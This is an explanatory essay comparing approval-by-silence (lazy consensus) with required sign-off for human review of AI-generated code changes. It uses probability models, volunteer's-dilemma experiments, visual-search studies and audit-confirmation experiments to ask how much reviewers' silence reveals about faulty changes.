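# Approval by silence and human review of AI-generated changes

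## What is approval by silence, and how does it differ from a required sign-off?

Under approval by silence, a group adopts a proposal unless somebody objects before a deadline. Governments call this the silence procedure, and NATO's members use it. Open-source software projects, which write their code in public and take changes from outsiders, call it lazy consensus. Under a required sign-off, the more familiar arrangement, a proposal takes effect only after someone with authority approves it. The choice between the two has become more pressing because AI systems now write many of the proposals that people have to review.

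Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little guidance, finds a bug in a program that handles uploaded files. It writes a fix and opens a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the project's main code. One or more maintainers, the people who look after the project, then review the change and decide whether to accept it. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), they consider whether the change fits the project's conventions and design as well as whether it is correct.

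An AI agent's pull request reaches four maintainers on a Tuesday. The fix works, but it also removes a check that kept oversized files out. Under approval by silence, the request comes with a note saying that the project will merge the change on Friday at noon unless someone objects. One maintainer reads the description, likes it and writes nothing. Another is on holiday. The other two mean to look but never do. Nobody objects, so on Friday the project merges the change and loses the check.

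Under the second procedure, the same four people behave in the same way, but the pull request stays open past Friday, until a maintainer approves it. She may notice the missing check. She may also see that the automated tests passed and approve the change without looking further, in which case the outcome is the same as under the first procedure, a few days later.

Approval by silence means that a project adopts a proposal unless someone objects before a deadline, whereas a required sign-off means that a reviewer must explicitly approve the proposal first. Some organisations have both rules. At the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, a vote on a code change ordinarily needs three votes in favour and none against. But a proposer who declares lazy consensus needs no votes and only has to announce that the change will go in "if no-one objects within three days".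 Projects that have chosen to review all code before it is added may not use lazy consensus for code.

### What a silence rule has to specify

"Unless someone objects" leaves four things open, and the answers decide how strict the rule is.

The first is who gets the notice. A message to a mailing list may reach hundreds of people and still miss the one who understands the changed file. Apache Airavata's *Lazy Consensus*, guidance from one Apache project, says the method requires everyone who cares about the project's health to watch what is happening as it happens.

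The objection window, the time reviewers have to object, varies widely. Apache projects commonly allow 72 hours, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Lazy Consensus* suggests seven days. In a simulation in Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, one person supervised four armed drones and had up to 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing.

A rule that treats silence as approval also has to define what counts as an objection. The Apache Software Foundation ignores a veto on code unless the objector gives a technical reason, such as a security hole. This prevents capricious vetoes, but it also excludes the vague unease that may be a reader's first sign of a subtle bug. Apache's voting customs let people who dislike an idea but cannot say why vote −0.5, which does not block the change.

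Finally, rules differ in what happens after an objection. At Apache, a valid veto stops a code change until the objector withdraws the veto, and nobody can overrule it. A milder rule might extend the period for objections or move the proposal to an ordinary vote.

Who is notified, how long they have to respond and what counts as an objection matter about as much as the choice between approval by silence and a required sign-off. If a project notifies two named specialists, gives them a week and treats any doubt as a block, its silence rule may well be stricter than a sign-off rule that lets any colleague approve. A project that posts a notice to a crowded list for an hour and requires objectors to prove harm has almost no review.

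### Where the two rules sit on the scale of automation

Engineers drew the same distinction for machines long before pull requests existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a task in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated machines. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce the scale, given below in slightly simplified wording.

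| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
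| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The sign-off rule is level 5, which automation researchers call management by consent. The machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the human approves. The silence rule is level 6, or management by exception, in which the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. Experiments comparing supervisors at these two levels have given mixed results. The phrase "human in the loop", common in AI policy, fits both levels equally well. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the phrase partly for this reason in *Humanwashing*, and want designers to state whether the machine acts unless halted or waits for a positive instruction.

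The scale describes one person working with one machine, but a software project has several reviewers. If a change needs only one sign-off, a single careless reviewer can let a fault in, whereas under approval by silence a single careful reviewer can keep it out by checking the change in time.

Level 7 in the table corresponds to review after adoption, in which people inspect a change once it is live. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the common designs for AI agents, along with approval before each consequential action and a mixed design in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. Open-source developers sometimes also use the term "lazy consensus" for review after adoption. Apache Airavata tells contributors who feel sure of the community's support to go ahead without announcing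 their work, as long as they are prepared to undo it if someone raises a valid objection. This is not a silence rule as defined above, because there is no objection window before the change takes effect.

At levels 8 to 10, a change gets no review, or gets one only if somebody thinks to ask. Changes often go unreviewed in practice. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The study interprets the difference as a sign that projects focus their limited attention on the changes they consider riskier.

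### How to tell rubber-stamping from justified approval

The common worry that silence rules turn into rubber-stamping usually rests on very high approval rates. These are weak evidence because most proposals may be sound, and a reviewer doing the job properly would then approve most of them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared the pull requests of five coding agents with those of people in popular projects and found that the agents' code had security smells (patterns that hint at a vulnerability) no more often than human code.

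Rubber-stamping means letting faulty proposals through at nearly the same rate as sound ones, whether by approving them or by staying silent. Measuring it requires both the share of sound proposals that pass (*s*) and the share of faulty ones that pass (*b*). If a fraction *f* of proposals is faulty, the overall approval rate is (1 − *f*)*s* + *fb*. When *f* is small, *b* hardly affects this rate, even though *b* is the more important number.

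Two teams can both approve 95% of proposals even if only one of them is rubber-stamping. Suppose each team receives 1,000 proposals, 50 of them faulty. The first team rejects 40 of the faulty proposals and, by mistake, 10 sound ones, so it approves 20% of the faulty proposals and 99% of the sound ones. The second team rubber-stamps. It rejects 50 proposals without regard to quality, and on average only two or three of those are faulty, so it approves about 95% of the faulty proposals and 95% of the sound ones.

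Research on how people rely on AI advice uses much the same test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, adopts a definition based on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a single correct acceptance rate. It lists several signs of over-reliance, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. The second team shows neither sign, because it approves 95% of proposals when 95% are sound, and it approves good and bad ones at the same rate. Comparing *s* with *b* does reveal that the team is not telling them apart.

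The detection rate, 1 − *b*, is the share of faulty proposals that reviewers object to or reject. It is not enough on its own either, because a reviewer who blocks everything detects every fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models acting as overseers, also records the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected. In one example, an overseer rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. Such an overseer is not rubber-stamping, but few projects could work with it. The study also records whether a rejection names the actual fault, because an overseer that rejects readily will sometimes be right by chance.

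In ordinary work, nobody knows how many proposals are faulty, because only some of the faults come to light later. Researchers therefore measure the detection rate with planted errors, which are known faults that they insert themselves. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. That gap of 34 percentage points shows they were not rubber-stamping, although more than half of the errors got through. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, so a detection rate measured on crude mistakes is a poor guide to the rate for subtle ones.

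The same measure works for both rules, except that under a silence rule only an objection made in time counts as a detection. A reviewer who notices the missing file-size check but decides not to object counts as having missed it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Cummings and Mitchell suspected it in some of their drone operators. This habit often accompanies rubber-stamping, but rubber-stamping is a result that can have other causes, such as reviewers lacking time or never receiving the notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, a failure of sign-off rules in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

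### Why organisations choose silence, and what AI changes

The most obvious reason to use approval by silence is speed. A proposer knows on Tuesday that the matter will close on Friday and can plan around it. The rule also saves reviewers' time, since those who have no objection need not write anything. According to Apache Airavata's guidance, fewer people object just for the sake of it, because agreeing takes no effort while objecting means proposing an alternative. This difference in effort could also discourage objections the project needs.

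Third, a required sign-off can cause deadlock. Under Apache's ordinary rule, a code change that doesn't get three favourable votes may remain an open issue until somebody removes it. This can happen even when nobody opposes the change, because everyone is busy. Under a silence rule, absent reviewers can't hold up a change, and anyone who wants to stop it has to object.

The Eclipse Foundation advises approval by silence where the proposer expects no objections and the decision has low impact or is easy to revise. DataLad's *Decision making process*, the rules of an open-source data-management project, makes lazy consensus (approval by silence) the default but requires formal votes for certain actions. Strategic actions, such as replacing the whole codebase, need a two-thirds majority.

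All these rules date from a time when writing a change took a person some effort, which limited how many changes arrived. Even then, as *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* recounts, the growing number of open pull requests strained maintainers. Coding agents have largely removed the limit. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, said on the podcast AI & I that agents had created 17 million pull requests in March on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, reviewed 50 policies, essays and product announcements about the pressure this puts on projects. The most common complaint, found in 35 of them, was that reviewers cannot keep up.

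They also cite Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on software teams. It compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use and reported that the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, while merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Treude and Baltes point out that the second figure may overstate the loss of scrutiny, because some developers now review code in conversation with an agent, which leaves no trace on the pull request. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects in AI research and found that about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by a human other than the author, compared with under 30% of those from accounts that submit changes in very large numbers, whether or not they use AI.

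The two rules have different effects when proposals arrive faster than reviewers can read them. Suppose a team can properly read 20 proposals a week but receives 100, of which 5% are faulty. Under a silence rule, the 80 unread proposals take effect on Friday, and about four of them are faulty. Under a sign-off rule, the 80 wait, and the queue grows by another 80 each week for as long as reviewers refuse to approve what they have not read. But they may soon start approving unread proposals. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when institutions have more to supervise than they can handle, reviewers keep approving at the usual pace, some of them in batches with little or no examination, and everything appears to work from the outside.

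## How much does a reviewer's silence reveal about a change?

How much a reviewer's silence reveals about a change depends on the detection rate, which is how likely the reviewers were to object if the change was faulty. When the Friday noon deadline passed for the change that removed the file-size check, none of the four maintainers had looked at the code. The proposer could see only that they had not objected. A maintainer who had tested the change for an hour and found nothing wrong would have looked the same.

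### The steps behind an objection

Before a faulty change draws an objection, a reviewer has to notice the proposal, read it, detect the fault, be willing to speak, and do so before the objection window closes. Failure at any step leaves silence. The detection rate *d* is the product of the five probabilities, each conditional on success at the steps before it:

*d* = P(notices) × P(reads) × P(detects) × P(speaks) × P(in time)

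The product of these probabilities falls quickly, even when each one is high. A reviewer who completes each step 90% of the time objects to only 59% of faulty changes, and one who completes each step 80% of the time objects to 33%. The detection rate also cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step, so if maintainers read 40% of changes, their detection rate is at most 40%, however skilled and outspoken they are.

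A sign-off rule removes some of these steps. A change that nobody notices does not go in, there is no deadline to miss, and a reviewer with a vague doubt can withhold her approval without having to argue against the change. But she still has to read the change and find the fault, and she can approve without doing either.

### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Under a silence rule, the reviewers read 40% of all changes, including 20 of the faulty ones. They spot the fault in half of those and report 80% of the faults they spot, so they stop 8 faulty changes and let 42 through. If they never object to a sound change, 992 changes pass, and about 4.2% of them are faulty, compared with 5% before review.

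Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(faulty | silence) = *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)*s*]

With *f* (the faulty share) at 0.05, *d* at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16 and *s* (the share of sound changes that pass) at 1, the numerator is 0.042 and the denominator is 0.992. Silence follows 84% of faulty changes and 100% of sound ones. Because these figures are so close, silence lowers the estimated risk only from 5% to about 4.2%. If nobody read anything, both figures would be 100% and the risk would stay at 5%.

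Suppose that under a sign-off rule the reviewers read 70% of changes, again spot half the faults they read, and reject every change in which they spot one. They stop 17.5 faulty changes on average, more than twice as many as under the silence rule, and the risk that a change that passes is faulty falls to about 3.3%. About two-thirds of the faults still get through. To bring the risk down to about 1%, reviewers would have to stop 40 of the 50 faulty changes.

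The example also suggests that encouraging reviewers to speak up does little when they leave most changes unread. Reviewers under the silence rule would stop 10 faulty changes instead of 8 if they reported every fault they spotted, but they would stop 20 if they read every change.

Assuming that reviewers choose what to read at random makes the silence rule look worse than it may be in practice. In many projects, reviewers give bug fixes more attention than changes to tests. If the 40% of changes that reviewers read included 60% of the faulty ones, reviewers would stop 12 faulty changes rather than 8.

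### When more changes arrive than anyone can read

A low reading rate can come from a lack of time rather than laziness. A team that receives 200 changes a week and has time to read 80 can read only 40% of them. The other 120 take effect unread under a silence rule, or join a queue under a sign-off rule. After four weeks, that queue holds 480 changes, which would take the team six weeks to read even if no new ones arrived.

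A queue like that puts pressure on reviewers. Authors want to build on changes that are still waiting, and bugs remain until their fixes are approved. Everyone can see the delay, but an approval given without reading looks like any other. Longer queues also seem to slow the reviews themselves. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of WebKit, an open-source browser engine, in which reviews tended to take longer when reviewers had more of them pending. It also mentions a commercial review tool that has recorded viewing times since 2006 so that managers can identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change.

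Suppose the sign-off team clears its queue by approving the 120 changes without reading them. It then reads 40% of changes, the same share as the team under the silence rule. Of the 50 faulty changes in every 1,000, it reads 20 and rejects 10, so about 4.0% of the changes that pass are faulty, compared with 4.2% under silence. Most of the sign-off rule's advantage in the worked example came from assuming that people would read 70% of changes. At 200 changes a week, that is 140 changes, or 60 more than this team has time to read.

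The team could instead skim all 200 changes in the same hours. Carefully reading 80 finds 20% of the faults, because it covers 40% of the changes and catches half the faults in them. Skimming would find more if reviewers spotted more than 20% of the faults.

A sign-off team can also refuse to approve changes it has not read. The queue then grows and makes the shortage of reviewers visible to everyone, so somebody may cut the number of proposals or find more reviewers. When silence counts as approval, the same shortage produces no queue and is easier to overlook.

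### Why more reviewers may not help

Adding reviewers may help less than a simple calculation implies. If four people each had a 16% chance of stopping a faulty change, and those chances were independent, at least one would object about half the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a fault subtle enough to escape one maintainer will often escape her colleagues, and a release deadline keeps all of them busy in the same week. The calculation also assumes that each person tries as hard in a group of four as she would alone.

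In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game that explains why a maintainer who notices a fault might not object. Every member of a group of *n* people receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. In review, the volunteer is a maintainer who objects to a faulty change, *b* is what each maintainer gains from keeping the fault out, and *c* is the time and awkwardness of objecting. A maintainer on her own will object, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing, but in a group each would prefer that somebody else did it.

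If the members are alike and cannot coordinate, the game has one equilibrium in which they all behave the same way. Each objects with a probability *p* that makes objecting and staying silent equally attractive. A member who objects gets *b* − *c* for certain. A member who stays silent gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 members objects, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Setting the two expected payoffs equal gives (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody objects, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows the results when *c* is a fifth of *b*.

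| Reviewers | Chance that each one objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, each added player makes the others less likely to volunteer, and this loss slightly outweighs what the new player adds. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, points out that the game also fits panels of experts, whose members may rely on a more attentive or hardworking colleague.

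Experiments have confirmed only part of this. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, with a benefit of €10 and a volunteering cost of €5 or €8. In groups of three, somebody volunteered 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, although the formula predicts none in about half the groups of 15 at the lower cost and in nearly four-fifths at the higher.

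A likely reason is that some people are more willing to help than others. In an experiment in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), participants could pay to help another participant who was losing money every second. About 30% of them never helped. A larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people, and participants in need got help sooner and more often when more bystanders were present. On this evidence, a bigger mailing list probably raises the chance that somebody objects to a fault everyone can see.

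For most faults, the experiments are a poor guide to review. The players knew that the group needed a volunteer, but a maintainer has to do most of the work, which is reading the change, before she knows whether there is anything to object to. If 5% of changes are faulty and she spots half of the faults, she finds one fault for every 40 changes she reads. Even a maintainer working alone would read them only if catching a fault mattered more to her than the effort of reading 40 changes. In a group, she can also hope that someone else has done the reading.

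Participants in Campos-Mercade's experiment knew exactly how much help the other person needed, which also ruled out two of psychologists' explanations for why bystanders hold back. One is that they fear looking foolish if they misjudge the situation. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both could easily arise under a silence rule. For example, a maintainer who is unsure about a change may see that nobody else has objected by Thursday and conclude that her colleagues have checked it, when they are waiting too.

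Waiting is risky when there is a deadline. Most of Campos-Mercade's participants helped immediately when they were the only one who could. With two potential helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Kopányi-Peuker describes an earlier experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to find one person willing to make an investment. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer came forward at the last moment. A code reviewer who waits that long may not have enough time left to understand the change.

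Rigby and colleagues tested for the bystander problem in real code reviews at Meta, where an author can ask a whole team to review a change without naming anyone. In spring 2023 the researchers divided 12,500 authors into two equal groups. For one group, whenever an author had named only a team, the software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest for that change. These changes spent 11.6% less time in review. The researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer, although one developer had worried that the assignments would take time away from other reviews.

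Meta uses a sign-off rule, under which a change can go ahead once at least one reviewer accepts it. Under that rule, diffuse responsibility delays changes. Under a silence rule, some of the delayed reviews would miss the deadline and the changes would go ahead unreviewed, so naming a reviewer might matter even more. The experiment did not measure whether named reviewers catch more faults. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, which suggests that they did not rush.

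### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who reads everything may miss a larger share of the faults when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect. The rarity of a particular kind of target matters too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

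Part of the effect may come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of other objects. Without a chance to correct themselves, they missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. A second group could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Many searchers had evidently seen the tool just as they pressed the "absent" key. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this kind of slip explains errors in slower work, such as reading X-rays, and cited a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity.

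In mammography, however, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe found that specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer cases were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Lapses of attention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

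Code review differs from all these tasks. A screener knows roughly what a weapon looks like and decides within seconds, while a code reviewer may spend half an hour reasoning about a kind of fault she has never met. No experiment described here shows that reviewers miss a larger share of faults as code improves. Even if they do, fewer faults would usually get through as the code got better. By Wolfe's figures, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500, and 3 in 1,000 images containing 10. The effect matters more for measurement, because a researcher who plants errors in half the changes under review may record a much higher detection rate than the same reviewers achieve in a normal week.

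Adding a second searcher does not reliably help people find rare targets either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

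### When silence counts as consent

Organisations often treat silence as agreement, whatever it reveals about the quality of a change. Philosophers have studied when that is fair, mostly because of an old argument that citizens consent to their government's authority simply by living under it. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, rejects that argument but accepts that silence can be real consent. His example is a company chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. The members say nothing, and by saying nothing they agree to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions:

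1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

By Simmons's account, a maintainer who never opened the message about the file-size check did not consent to it, because she did not know that a decision was pending. This is true even though the project gave three days' notice with a clear deadline, she could have objected with a short reply, and nobody would have punished her for objecting. A maintainer who read the description, liked it and wrote nothing did consent, provided he knew that silence counted as approval, even though he never looked at the code. Such consent authorises the change without showing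 that anyone has checked it.

The conditions also allow for reluctance, so a project can meet all five and still miss objections. Simmons says that board members who are merely nervous about speaking to the chairman, or afraid that he might not give them a lift to the station, still consent by staying silent. In the chain of steps, the same nervousness lowers the chance that a reviewer who has found a fault will report it.

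Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, disputes that consent by silence requires awareness. He imagines a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement, and argues that the others could reasonably tell him he had consented, because he was responsible for not paying attention. He adds that people might join a board knowing that their silence will count as consent whatever they intend. A maintainer is in much the same position if she joined a project with a written silence rule and then ignored her messages, but not if she was in hospital that week, since she could hardly be blamed for missing the notice.

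On Edward's view, then, the project might be entitled to hold the first of these maintainers to the decision. But her silence would still be no evidence about the code, because she would have been silent whether the change was sound or faulty. If none of the other maintainers had read the change either, it would be just as likely to be faulty on Friday afternoon as it had been on Tuesday.

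## Do people catch fewer errors when they reply only to object?

They probably do. The best evidence comes from auditing experiments in which researchers planted errors. In one experiment, customers who had to reply either way reported 46% of the errors, while those who had to reply only if something was wrong reported 19%. Part of that gap has causes other than the reply rule.

Auditors can check whether a company's customers owe what its books show by sending them one of three kinds of letter. In a positive request, the auditor states the balance and asks for a reply whether the balance is right or wrong. In a negative request, the auditor states the balance and asks for a reply only if it is wrong. In a blank request, the auditor leaves the balance out and asks the customer to supply it.

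A negative request works like a silence rule because the auditor treats a missing reply as agreement. A positive request works like a sign-off rule because the balance remains unconfirmed if the customer doesn't answer, and the auditor has to write again or look for other evidence, such as a later payment.

### Wrong balances at a clothing shop

*An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (Yeary, 1975) used the accounts of a men's clothing shop in Stillwater, Oklahoma, whose customers owed $73 on average. Yeary picked customers at random, divided them into six groups of about 70, and sent them letters that looked like part of a routine audit and directed replies to a local accounting firm. In four groups, the stated balance was wrong by 5% or 20%, too high for half of the customers and too low for the rest.

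| Letter | Customers | Right reply | Wrong reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, wrong balance | 136 | 26 (19%) | 1 (1%) | 109 (80%) |
| Positive, wrong balance | 136 | 63 (46%) | 42 (31%) | 31 (23%) |
| Positive, correct balance | 70 | 57 (81%) | 0 | 13 (19%) |
| Blank | 70 | 38 (54%) | 8 (11%) | 23 (33%) |

One more customer returned the blank form without filling in a figure.

Positive requests drew more than twice as many objections to wrong balances as negative ones. They also led 42 customers, 40% of those who replied, to sign for a wrong balance. Many had evidently not checked. Even so, customers as a group did distinguish between correct and wrong balances, confirming 81% of the correct ones and 31% of the wrong ones.

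Yeary sent no negative requests with correct balances, so we can't make the same comparison for silence. The assumption most favourable to silence is that nobody would have objected to a correct balance. On that assumption, if 5% of the shop's balances were wrong, a balance that drew no objection after a negative request would still have about a 4% chance of being wrong. After a signed confirmation, the chance would be about 2%.

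The 31 customers who ignored a positive request with a wrong balance did less harm than the 109 who ignored a negative request with a wrong balance, because the auditor knew that nobody had confirmed those 31 balances. But 13 customers with correct balances also failed to reply to positive requests, and an auditor would have had to follow up on them and would have found no error.

### Reminders, stamps and small sums

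After about two weeks, Yeary wrote again to everyone who had not answered a positive or blank request. The negative requests had no second mailing. With a negative request, satisfied customers are expected not to reply, so the auditor can't tell whom to remind.

In response to the first mailing alone, 50 of the 136 customers (37%) who were sent positive requests with wrong balances objected, compared with 19% of those sent negative requests. The reminders therefore account for about a third of the overall gap. The rest would not often arise by chance in groups of this size.

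The reminders produced 13 correct objections and 22 confirmations of wrong balances, so only 37% of these replies were right, compared with 71% of replies to the first letter. People who ignore a first letter may be more careless, or being chased may make them sign just to be done with it. Either way, when a team chases reviewers for approvals, some of those approvals will probably be weak evidence that the changes are correct.

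Apart from the reply rule, the letters also differed in return postage. Positive requests came with a stamped reply envelope and negative requests did not, so a customer who wanted to object had to find an envelope and pay for a stamp. The typical 5% error was worth about $4. By chance, the 20% errors were also smaller in the negative groups, averaging roughly $10 against $16 in the positive groups. Nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the remaining gap would have persisted if objecting had been equally easy.

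Customers caught larger errors more often, at least with positive requests, reporting 39% of the 5% errors and 54% of the 20% errors. With negative requests, they reported 18% of the 5% errors and 21% of the 20% errors, so most people let even a 20% error pass. Reporting rates were similar whether the error favoured the shop or the customer, which suggests that few of those who stayed silent had noticed an error in their favour and chosen not to mention it.

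### Asking for the figure instead

A blank request doesn't state a balance, so the customer can't sign it without checking. She has to look up the balance or remember it. This takes more effort, and a third of the customers ignored the blank request, compared with 19% of those who received a positive request with a correct balance.

From these numbers, Yeary judged the positive request better when the company keeps good records, and the blank one better when the auditor suspects errors. His data support the blank request more strongly than a comparison of correct replies suggests. Customers sent a blank request never see the shop's figure, so they would answer the same way whether or not it was wrong. Of the 70, 46 supplied a figure. If the shop's balances had been wrong, nearly all of those figures would have disagreed with them, revealing about 66% of the errors, compared with 46% for positive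 requests.

The drawback is false alarms. Eight customers gave a wrong figure when the shop's records were right, and an auditor would have had to investigate each case. *Selection Among Alternative Confirmation Forms* (Warren, 1973) reports a much worse result from an experiment at a university credit union. Only 53% of members answered a blank request, compared with 74% for a positive one, and fewer than half of the figures supplied on the blank requests matched the credit union's books.

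Some people may have answered from memory. Warren describes an earlier study by E. Scott Maynes, who asked members of another credit union for their savings balances. Among those he told to consult their records, 85% came within 1% of the true figure, compared with 49% of those he told not to. People who receive a blank request have to produce an answer, but they can do so without looking it up. Similarly, if a project asked reviewers for their own answer before showing them an AI system's, they could give one without checking it.

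### What the other experiments found

Three other experiments compared positive and negative requests, and in each of them people who received positive requests reported more of the errors.

| Experiment | Planted error | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | Altered code number on a bank statement | 59% | 44% |
| Hubbard and Bullington | Fuel company balance, usually wrong by a few percent | 49% | 40% |
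| Warren | Credit union balance wrong by 5% or 10% | 29% | 17% |
| Yeary | Shop balance wrong by 5% or 20% | 46% | 19% |

In 1966, Gordon Davis, John Neter and Roger Palmer worked with a bank in Saint Paul, Minnesota. The bank would not send out false balances, so the researchers added a code number to each statement and altered it on the copy that customers were to compare. About 91% of the customers answered the positive request, but only 59% reported the altered number, so nearly a third replied without reporting it, much the same share as at the clothing shop. According to Warren, the researchers thought the difference between the two forms was mainly due to reminders, which again went only to people with positive requests. The code number was also a poor substitute for a balance, because customers had no reason to care whether it was right.

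Thomas Hubbard and Jerry Bullington used real balances at a heating-fuel distributor in Virginia and planted 68 errors with each form. Detection rates differed by nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but with so few customers they could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Customers who had recently received a monthly statement caught fewer errors. Hubbard and Bullington think people who have just seen a statement they agree with pay less attention to a request to confirm it.

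Warren's figures need correcting before they can be compared with the others, because his 29% is a share of the people who answered a positive request, while his 17% is a share of everyone who received a negative one. Of the 299 members who were sent a positive request with a wrong balance, 221 replied. Counting all 299 lowers the detection rate for positive requests to about 21%, only four points above the rate for negative requests, and the positive requests also benefited from a second mailing.

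Warren also sent 60 negative requests with correct balances. About 21% of the members who received them objected, slightly more than the 17% who objected to wrong balances, so silence gave the auditor almost no information about whether a balance was correct. Among people who answered positive requests, 95% confirmed a correct balance and 71% confirmed a wrong one, so their replies gave the auditor some information.

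The members who wrongly objected may have compared the balance in the letter with a more recent one, since the letters went out more than three weeks after the balance date and Warren had arranged for the credit union to hold back its quarterly statements. The group was also small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the few objections a silence rule produces are correct.

### How far the results carry

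All four experiments are about half a century old, and each used the customers of a single organisation. The sums were also small, and a customer who ignores a $4 error on a clothing account might look harder at one of $400.

In an experiment involving more money, Eugene Sauls arranged for a Chicago bank to overstate 30 customers' loans by about 10%, or $120 on average, in positive requests. Yeary reports that 13 customers objected, 17 did not reply, and nobody confirmed the wrong balance. The sample is too small to settle anything, but the result fits the idea that higher stakes stop people from signing carelessly but do little to make them reply.

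Unlike these customers, a software maintainer has some responsibility for the outcome and some skill at finding faults. But the customers had a far easier task, since they only had to compare two numbers, and they lost money if the mistake went against them. So many of them failed, under either rule, that there is reason to doubt that reviewers with harder tasks will do well merely because a procedure lets them object.

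In the experiments, asking for a reply either way seems to raise the detection rate, but the clearest difference comes from one small shop, and reminders and postage explain part of that difference. A sign-off rule also shows who has not answered, which is the advantage that depends least on the numbers.

### What the audit profession decided

Negative requests have survived partly because they take less time to handle. Twelve accounting firms told Warren how long they would need to handle 100 letters of each kind, and their estimates averaged 7.7 hours for negative requests and 12.7 for positive ones.

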